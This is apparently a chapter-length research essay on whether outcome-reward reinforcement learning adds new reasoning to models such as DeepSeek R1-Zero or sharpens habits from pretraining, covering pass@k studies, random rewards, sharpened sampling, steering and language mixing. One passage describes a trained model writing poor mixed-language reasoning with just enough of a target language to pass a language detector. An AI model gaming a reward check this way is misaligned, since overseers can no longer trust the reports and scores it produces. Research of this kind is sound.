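Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this by giving a model the habits it lacked. They used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out similarly bad at the game. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified its work and backtracked much more than Llama did, and it also set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often.

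Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when the fine-tuning solutions displayed the habits but were all wrong. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length as the real solutions, left its accuracy at 30% to 35%. So Llama needed the habits and gained nothing from longer solutions or correct answers. The team got a similar result by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits, which is closer to how DeepSeek-V3-Base would have acquired them.

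Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the initial habits are a precondition for effective learning. That may be too strong as a general rule, since Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model improved a great deal despite starting with almost no reflection. Both results can hold if even a rare habit is enough, provided it sometimes appears in the model's samples. Mistral's 24 billion parameters may also have helped, because Gandhi and colleagues found most of the habits more often in a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the small one.

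Tang and colleagues report that self-verification and an anthropomorphic manner appeared in their trillion-parameter model without anyone asking for them. They divide its training into a phase of "discovery" and a longer one of "sharpening", so they credit reward with some of both. But they describe discovery as unlocking dormant pathways, and they designed the first stage to amplify reasoning that the base model produces with very low probability. By that description, the base model could already occasionally write even the reasoning they count as discovered. A base model from 2026 may also have been trained on R1's published reasoning, which makes it a less clean test than DeepSeek-V3-Base.

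### Frequency and timing

The base model's reflections suggest that reward sharpened an existing habit, but a model can reflect on its answers without doing so at the right times. Suppose a model's attempts are right half the time, and it starts over after 40% of them, whether or not they are right. Its answers get longer, but it is still right half the time. The solver and checker described earlier also start over 40% of the time, but mostly after errors, and they reach 75% accuracy. Reward could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new phrases.

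Some evidence suggests that this happens. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct one. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in the right format, and its answers got shorter. It then began to earn the full reward by retrying more often, and its answers got longer again. The team concludes that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, although superficial reflection also became more common for a while. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the trained Mistral-Small-24B substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and tries another possibility, which is correct. DeepSeek's equation with the nested roots requires this kind of check.

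The increase in frequency is indirect evidence of better timing. If starting over made no difference to accuracy, answers that start over would have an average advantage of about zero, and GRPO would not consistently reinforce them, apart from any bias due to length. But none of these studies compared how often DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero question correct steps and incorrect ones. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much reward improved R1-Zero's timing.

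The reward can also preserve a habit while removing the commentary that came with it. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it stopped commenting and just tried combinations until one worked. When they had first taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and working backward.

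This is some evidence against the simulacrum view, because in these small models reward seems to have selected individual habits rather than a whole character. But when Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama only backtracking and one of the two weaker habits, the weaker habit survived training. So a trait that reward doesn't favor can persist alongside one that it does, at least when the model has few other useful habits.

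## Whether reward added new reasoning or made existing reasoning more likely

Better-timed reflection would raise a model's scores without teaching it any new way to reason. This would be a case of sharpening, in which training makes outputs the base model could already produce more likely and adds no new ones. If outcome reward only sharpens, DeepSeek-V3-Base should solve nearly everything R1-Zero can, given enough tries. Most of the evidence on this comes from smaller models that other groups trained in a similar way.

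### Counting problems solved at least once

Researchers test for sharpening with pass@k. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The choice of k can reverse a comparison, as two imaginary models show:

| Tries per problem | Right 5% of the time on every problem | Always right on 80% of problems, never on the rest |
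|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

With one try per problem, a model that always solves the same 80% of problems scores far higher than a model with a 5% chance of solving each one. With 64 tries, the first model scores lower, because more tries don't help it with the other 20%. If training turned the second model into the first, its single-try score would rise sixteenfold, but it would lose the ability to solve a fifth of the problems.

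Taking exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number n, count the c right ones, and work out how often a random choice of k would include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

The number of tries also has to be limited, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually write any solution, as would a program that picks tokens at random. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means that it solves it within a few hundred or a few thousand tries.

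### Base models with hundreds of tries

The best-known comparison is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions of the same models trained by outcome reward. Many of the trained versions came from the zero RL runs of Zeng and colleagues. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained version, with no worked examples, and the team sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem.

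The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. A model from Liu and colleagues and another called DAPO-32B led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one try, but still lost that lead with more tries. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams.

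They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points, using 821 similar problems and MATH-500, a standard set of 500 from MATH. These were the scores under GRPO:

| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 try | Competition problems, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
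| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model solved about 7 fewer of the 821 competition problems than the base model when each had 256 tries, and 5 more on MATH-500. These differences are too small to show that reward had narrowed what the model could solve. By step 450 it solved about 43 fewer competition problems, which is harder to dismiss. The larger change at every stage was in the one-try score on MATH-500, which more than doubled while the 256-try score gained little.

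Nearly all the problems that the trained models solved were ones their starting models had also solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

A theoretical result may explain the losses. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Without a KL penalty, training in this setting leaves only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. A rare strategy that works on ordinary problems would disappear, even if it was the only one that worked on some harder problem.

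Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. But perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide a single very unlikely one. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token adds only 0.014 to the average negative log-probability and raises the perplexity by 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the solution. The pass@k results are therefore better evidence than the perplexity results.

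### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

A model with hundreds of tries may get a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Base models give more varied answers than trained ones, which gives them more chances to guess correctly and could make their high scores at large k misleading.

This objection is much weaker for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The starting models still caught up there, which is evidence against luck as the main explanation. However, they were not pure base models, since one had been trained to follow instructions and another on R1's reasoning.

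For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they looked at questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. The base model solved 25 such questions and reasoned correctly at least once on 24. The trained model also solved 25, with correct reasoning on 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, with correct reasoning on five of the six the team could judge, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model's correct answers were due to luck.

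Judging the reasoning is harder than it sounds. One of the base model's solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is about the 900 residents of "Aimeville", who own various combinations of four things. Adding up the owners of each thing gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2,024. The number who own all four, X, then follows from

900 = 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

so 3X = 219 and X = 73. After two failed attempts, the model reaches this formula and the answer 73. But it writes 1,924 for the total and 805 for 437 + 2 × 234, which is really 905. The two errors of 100 cancel out. A lenient reader would credit the model with the right method, while a strict one would count the solution as luck.

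The same doubt applies to trained models, because outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a model's written steps affect its answer and whether GPT-4o-mini can check them. Training improved both measures on geometry problems, but the paper concludes that outcome reward doesn't guarantee this. A fair comparison of the base and trained models would therefore count an answer only if the model's reasoning supports it.

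### Longer training and harder problems

The strongest claim that reward creates new reasoning comes from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study of longer training that used a KL penalty, periodic replacement of the reference model and a varied set of tasks. *ProRL* reports that the trained models beat the base model across a wide range of pass@k tests, including on tasks where the base model failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains depended on how well the base model could already do a task and on how long training lasted.

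DeepSeek also replaced the reference model during R1-Zero's long training run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference comes to outweigh the reward. Replacing the reference prevents this stall. Yue and colleagues' runs lasted at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so they may have ended too early for new reasoning to appear.

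There are two reasons for caution. First, "base model" in this work may mean a model that has already been trained beyond pretraining. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses the same combination of a penalty and reference replacement, starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's reasoning. Comparing the result with that starting point shows what further reinforcement learning added, but little about what reward does to a model with only pretraining. Second, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that ProRL's improvement stagnated or even reversed after thousands of steps.

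*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results with Yue and colleagues'. It tracks individual problems and finds that during training the model learns to solve some that the base model failed in 256 tries, but stops being able to solve others, so the total can still fall. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on easier ones could lower it. On this account, the narrowing comes from training for too long on problems the model can already solve.

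Some of the newly solvable problems could be due to chance. If a base model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 tries, even without any training. Failing 256 times is compatible with a success rate as high as about 1.2%. The rise in the overall score is better evidence of new reasoning, because that score isn't limited to problems the base model failed the first time.

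Other 2026 studies, which examine the models' internals, also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features with almost no link to reasoning early in training and a clear link by the end, and concludes that reward seems to create them from scratch. But these features could have already existed and served some other purpose before training linked them to reasoning.

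Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue for sharpening in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through 13 stages of training. They planted errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, so the model's internal representation of errors did not become clearer. But its accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge, though the rise is what one would expect if training had added a little.

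These results suggest that most of the improvement in one-try accuracy comes from sharpening, and that some training runs also add a smaller number of new solutions. Researchers have also tested sharpening more directly by trying to get the benefits of outcome reward without its information, or without training the base model at all.

### Training on random and wrong rewards

If reward mainly strengthens habits a model already has, even a useless reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

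| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on any of the weak or false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

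The model may have used code mainly on easier questions, which could explain the link with code. To test this, the team made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15 points to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models, and of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which reasoned better in words.

A random reward favors no answer on average, but the clip in GRPO tends to favor tokens that were already likely. Suppose ε is 0.2. For a token with a probability of 90%, the clip limits decreases at 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which a probability can't reach. The clip therefore cancels some of the random decreases and none of the increases. For a token at 1%, it limits both, at 0.8% and 1.2%. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse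 by chance.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices less varied. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the false rewards push Qwen toward recalling stored answers. The results on AIME 2025 are consistent with that. Its questions were written after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the weak and false rewards changed scores on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better.

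Shao and colleagues found that false rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes harmed them, but later work shows that Qwen models aren't the only ones that can improve with such rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a version of OLMo-2 went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems after training with random rewards. Its training questions were strings of random tokens with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains seem to depend on whether pretraining gave the model a useful habit that is already common enough for random rewards to strengthen.

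Rewards given by coin toss can't teach a model to want right answers, so these experiments show that a large rise in test scores is poor evidence that reward has given the model an aim. They don't show that correct rewards work the same way. When Shao and colleagues rewarded right answers, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning something more.

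### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they sampled answers from the base model without changing the model itself. Their method aims to sample each answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability of x under the base model and α is 4. An answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 3⁴, or 81, times as likely, and the method never checks whether either answer is right.

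Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model can write only AB, BA or BB, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. It starts with B 60% of the time, and setting the temperature to 1/4 raises that to about 84%. Raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power instead gives AB a weight of 0.0256 and the other two 0.0081 each, so the model starts with A about 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers favors a first step that leads to one very likely answer over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

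Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes 192 tokens, then picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version or the old one by a rule that favors the likelier text. After ten such rewrites it adds another 192 tokens and repeats the process. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave the following results, alongside those of GRPO training on MATH problems:

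| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, sharpened sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and on HumanEval it outperformed GRPO. It also kept the base model's variety, matching its pass@k at large k, where GRPO fell behind. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

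Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from reward training may therefore reflect a poor baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning researchers should not claim better reasoning unless their trained model at least beats an untrained one with a good prompt.

The test has serious limits as a guide to R1-Zero. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized MATH solutions, those would be among its most likely texts, and sharpening would produce them. The third model Karan and Du tested, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, wasn't a base model, and GRPO barely improved it on MATH-500, so beating GRPO there is weak evidence. The method may not help on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and got 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems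 from 2025, it got 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for always choosing the most likely token. The share of responses with no final answer nearly doubled, to 22.4%.

R1-Zero also wrote longer answers, running to thousands of tokens, whereas the GRPO-trained model in Karan and Du's test averaged 671. Sharpened sampling becomes less efficient as answers get longer. By their formula, it takes about 9 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a 679-token answer, and would take about 130 times as many for one of 10,000 tokens.

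### Steering a base model into reasoning

A base model might have every reasoning habit it needs but use them at the wrong times. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using a trained model to determine when its base model should use each habit. The main cases were the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which another group had trained from Qwen2.5 base models by zero RL.

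The researchers first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a pattern that pushes the base model toward that kind of reasoning when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the answer while the trained model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the autoencoder identified the kind of reasoning the trained model was about to use, and the matching vector steered the base model toward it, though the base model still generated the words.

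| Size of model | Base model on MATH-500 | Base model with steering | Trained model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

On average across these models and three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap while acting on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models that had learned from worked examples of reasoning, it closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its existing habits, whereas learning from examples installs new ones. This is close to the router view, in which training adds a new way of selecting among things the model could already do.

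The controls support the idea that the kind of reasoning matters. In the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, choosing a kind at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

But the base model has help from the trained model, which reads every line and signals where to intervene. Venhoff and colleagues also fitted the vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's next token. They argue that so few interventions couldn't convey the answers, but the number of interventions alone doesn't establish this. A choice among 15 vectors carries up to 3.9 bits of information, so 100 choices could carry up to 390 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only 10. The vectors probably don't encode answers this way, but the trained model may still contribute judgments about the problem that the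 base model couldn't make.

The average also combines small and large models, which gave different results. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder tests. The rest of the gap might come from new reasoning, or it might remain because steering with a handful of vectors is crude.

### From the stand-ins to R1-Zero

Neither Yue and colleagues' comparison nor any of the three direct tests used R1-Zero or DeepSeek-V3-Base. The largest base model in these studies had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and most had 7 billion or fewer. DeepSeek's first attempts with small general models failed, so results from small models may not predict what reward can do for a large one. R1-Zero also trained for much longer than the models in these studies, so it had more time to learn something new and to lose solutions it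 rarely used.

R1-Zero's published scores don't show whether reward added new reasoning or made existing reasoning more likely. The most common of its 64 answers was right for 86.7% of AIME 2024 problems, so its pass@64 must be at least that high. At the start of training, the model averaged 15.6% on one try. Its pass@64 could then have been anywhere from 15.6%, if it always solved a few problems and never the rest, to above 99.9%, if it had a 15.6% chance on every problem. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base with eight tries per question, which is too few to find the base model's limit. Sampling 1,024 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems would take 30,720 answers per model, far fewer than the 5.3 million that R1-Zero wrote in training.

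If someone ran that test and found problems that only R1-Zero could solve, this would show that reward had added an ability. It wouldn't show that the ability belongs to an optimizer with no persona, because a character can learn. Training could improve a simulated writer's mathematics without changing the writer's other traits, just as a student can master a new technique without losing their personality.

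If DeepSeek-V3-Base instead solved everything R1-Zero could, that would count against the claim that reward built new machinery for reasoning. It would not count against the modest optimizer view, which already accepts that the abilities came from pretraining. The result also would not show that R1-Zero was playing a character. The experiments with stand-ins improved scores by making code more common, by favoring likely text and by changing when a model used its existing habits, and none of these requires a persona. Pass@k measures only whether a model reaches a right answer within k attempts, not which character seems to be writing. Evidence for a character would have to come from traits that did not affect the checker's score, such as the language R1-Zero reasoned in.

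## What the mixed languages and unreadable reasoning show

R1-Zero's reward depended on the final answer and the tags, so the model could start a solution in Chinese and finish it in English without losing reward. DeepSeek reports that it occasionally did, and that its reasoning was often hard to read. The reward neither encouraged nor discouraged these habits, so they may show what the model brought from pretraining and what it picked up during reinforcement learning.

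### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek says little about the mixed languages or the unreadable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions poor readability and chains of thought that occasionally combine English and Chinese. The best-known excerpt of R1-Zero's reasoning, the "aha moment" passage, is entirely in English. It puts several steps of algebra on a line, joined by arrows, but anyone who remembers school algebra can follow it.

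When DeepSeek chose R1-Zero solutions for R1's cold-start examples, it used automatic rules to remove those with repetition or mixed languages. Some mixing evidently got past the rules, because DeepSeek then had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, refine the remaining solutions with the instruction to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

DeepSeek's strongest description of unreadable reasoning, "chaotic and difficult to read", refers to some of R1's output after its first round of reinforcement learning, not to R1-Zero's. DeepSeek removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code from that output. By then, R1 had already learned from conversational examples and been rewarded for keeping to one language. A model can therefore still produce untidy reasoning after a good deal of deliberate shaping.

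### Inheritance, usefulness and drift

If R1-Zero inherited its language mixing from the base model, it should mix the languages that were common in pretraining. Forcing it to use one language should make it less accurate if mixing helped it reach right answers, but not if the mixing was drift that didn't help. Both possibilities are compatible with inheritance, which explains where the languages came from but not why training left them mixed.

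DeepSeek leans toward the view that the language mixing came from the base model, writing that the mostly Chinese and English pretraining text "might be the cause." The mixed languages match that text, but this is weak evidence because all the reinforcement learning questions that DeepSeek describes were also in Chinese or English. During R1's later training, DeepSeek noticed mixing particularly when the questions came in several languages, so the questions may also contribute to it.

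Experiments with other languages help separate the two influences. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that GRPO pushed every tested model toward the dominant language of its pretraining. The shift was slight for Chinese and Japanese, moderate for Korean, and severe for Thai and Ukrainian, which are much rarer in pretraining text. One model kept to its language while training on school word problems but drifted to English when the researchers added harder ones. Measures to prevent the drift only partly worked and removed much of the accuracy gained from training.

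These results suggest that language mixing is both inherited from pretraining and useful for reasoning. Pretraining makes a model better at reasoning in some languages than in others, and reward then favors the languages it reasons in better, especially on hard problems. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that the languages a model mixes in match its internal language preferences.

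*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found the same tendency when it examined a method that rewards a model for reasoning in a target language, as judged by a language detector, and for matching good reasoning in another language, as judged by a stronger model. The trained model often wrote poor reasoning that mixed many Chinese and English words with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. R1-Zero was trained without a language detector or a judge model, but Chinese and English were its strong languages too.

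### A reward for staying in one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, it tried to stop the mixing with a language consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 100 words of a 1,000-word chain of thought are in the wrong language, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. GRPO can magnify a difference of 0.1, which is small compared with the 1 point for a right answer, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

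Suppose that 8 of 16 answers keep to one language and the other 8 get 0.9 for language. All 16 have the correct format. The advantages then depend on how many answers are right:

| Answer | Advantage if all 16 are right | Advantage if half of each kind are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, one language | +1.00 | +1.09 |
| Right, mixed | −1.00 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, one language | none | −0.90 |
| Wrong, mixed | none | −1.09 |

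The language reward therefore has its strongest effect on questions that the model always gets right. In R1-Zero's training, the model learned nothing from a group of answers that were all correct, so any language mixing in them went uncorrected.

DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a model with and without it. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. Math scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

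This experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rather than R1-Zero. The distilled model has about a hundredth as many parameters and a different base model, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on many examples of tidy, worked reasoning.

The falling consistency doesn't show that mixing was useful. A model that starts out with nearly all its words in one language can hardly become more consistent, so even changes that serve no purpose will lower its consistency. The mathematics result suggests that mixing made no difference there. The coding result is some evidence that mixing helped, but it has other possible explanations. Any second reward competes with the reward for right answers, and a measure based on the share of words might also penalize a model for using English programming terms while reasoning in Chinese.

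DeepSeek's scores for the stages of R1's training allow a rougher comparison on the full-size model. The middle column gives scores after fine-tuning on the cold-start examples, and the last column gives scores for the same model after reinforcement learning with the language reward.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
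| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% |

The model was already 30 points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad before it was trained with the language reward, and 14 points behind afterward. DeepSeek attributes the earlier gap to the small number of cold-start examples. Those examples were also in one language, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap came from the language and how much from the fine-tuning. In programming, the model that kept to one language did much better than R1-Zero, which is the opposite of what the small experiment would suggest.

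### Forcing a model to think in Chinese

The most direct way to test whether language mixing is useful is to prevent a finished model from switching. Li, Xin and colleagues did this in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), using Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and the MATH-500 questions in English and in Chinese translation. When free to switch, the model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese questions, averaging about seven switches per question, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English ones.

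Many of the switches resemble those of a bilingual person. In the middle of a Chinese sentence, the model writes that a division becomes "undefined", a word that takes one token in English and two in Chinese. It uses the English name for "polynomial long division". It interrupts Chinese reasoning with "wait a minute", and it sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck, though it often still fails to solve the problem.

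Li and colleagues then blocked English words, so that the model had to answer the Chinese questions in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But the same restriction made the model more accurate on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words could itself hurt performance, because it forces the model away from what it was about to write. The improvement on the examination questions suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain the results. A more natural explanation is that the model reasons best about material in the language in which it mostly encountered it. MATH problems come from English sources, whereas the examination questions probably appear mostly in Chinese.

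There is little sign that mixing languages works better than using the right one throughout. With no restriction on language, QwQ-32B-Preview did about equally well on the English and Chinese versions of MATH-500, although it mixed languages constantly on the Chinese version and almost never on the English one. Mixing seems to have let it recover on the Chinese questions an ability it already had in English.

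The team also trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether a language switch would turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. They used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination questions, although the gains varied considerably between five random splits of the data. Much like the router in the router view, the probe contributes no mathematics and only influences which language comes next. These gains suggest that the model often switched languages at the wrong time.

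Li and colleagues found that a small model, Tina-Open-RS1, mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on. GRPO compares groups of answers to the same question, and within those groups mixed answers were right more often, so training strengthened them. Because the question is the same within each group, easier questions can't explain the difference. But this doesn't show that switching languages caused the right answers, since GRPO strengthens everything in a right answer, whether or not it helped.

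In *Logic-RL*, however, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that mixing languages harmed reasoning. Li and colleagues give this result little weight because it came from a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles, but their own tests covered only mathematics.

### How often R1-Zero switched

Before these experiments, Li and colleagues measured mixing in several models, including R1-Zero and its base. These are the results for the Chinese version of MATH-500:

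| Model | Questions with mixing | Switches per question | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

On the English version, R1-Zero and R1 never switched, while DeepSeek-V3-Base did so on 4.2% of questions.

Li and colleagues conclude from a wider set of models that training with outcome reward triggers language mixing. The figures for R1-Zero don't fit this conclusion. It is the only model in the comparison that went straight from pretraining to outcome reward, and it mixed languages on a third as many Chinese questions as its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers discount DeepSeek-V3-Base because it often produced irrelevant text and failed to stop. They also call their conclusion preliminary, since the other reward-trained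 models had usually had other kinds of training too.

The comparison favors the view that R1-Zero inherited its language switching from the base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already switch languages before DeepSeek applied any reward, even if much of that switching was rambling. The reward may have made switching less common, if only by teaching the model to stay on the question.

R1-Zero also switched languages less than R1, which is surprising because DeepSeek trained R1 to keep to one language. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of changing language at each of 100 points in an answer. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will switch at least once in about 87% of its answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). With greedy decoding it will never switch,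 because staying in the same language is always more likely. DeepSeek normally used random sampling when training and testing R1-Zero, so the greedy figures probably understate how much mixing DeepSeek saw.

The two models also seem to have mixed languages in different ways. R1-Zero averaged about two switches per mixed-language answer, enough to go into English once and back. R1 averaged about 16, yet a smaller share of its text was in the other language. So R1-Zero probably wrote whole passages in English, while R1 inserted single words and phrases. Searching for the most precise term would explain R1's pattern better than R1-Zero's.

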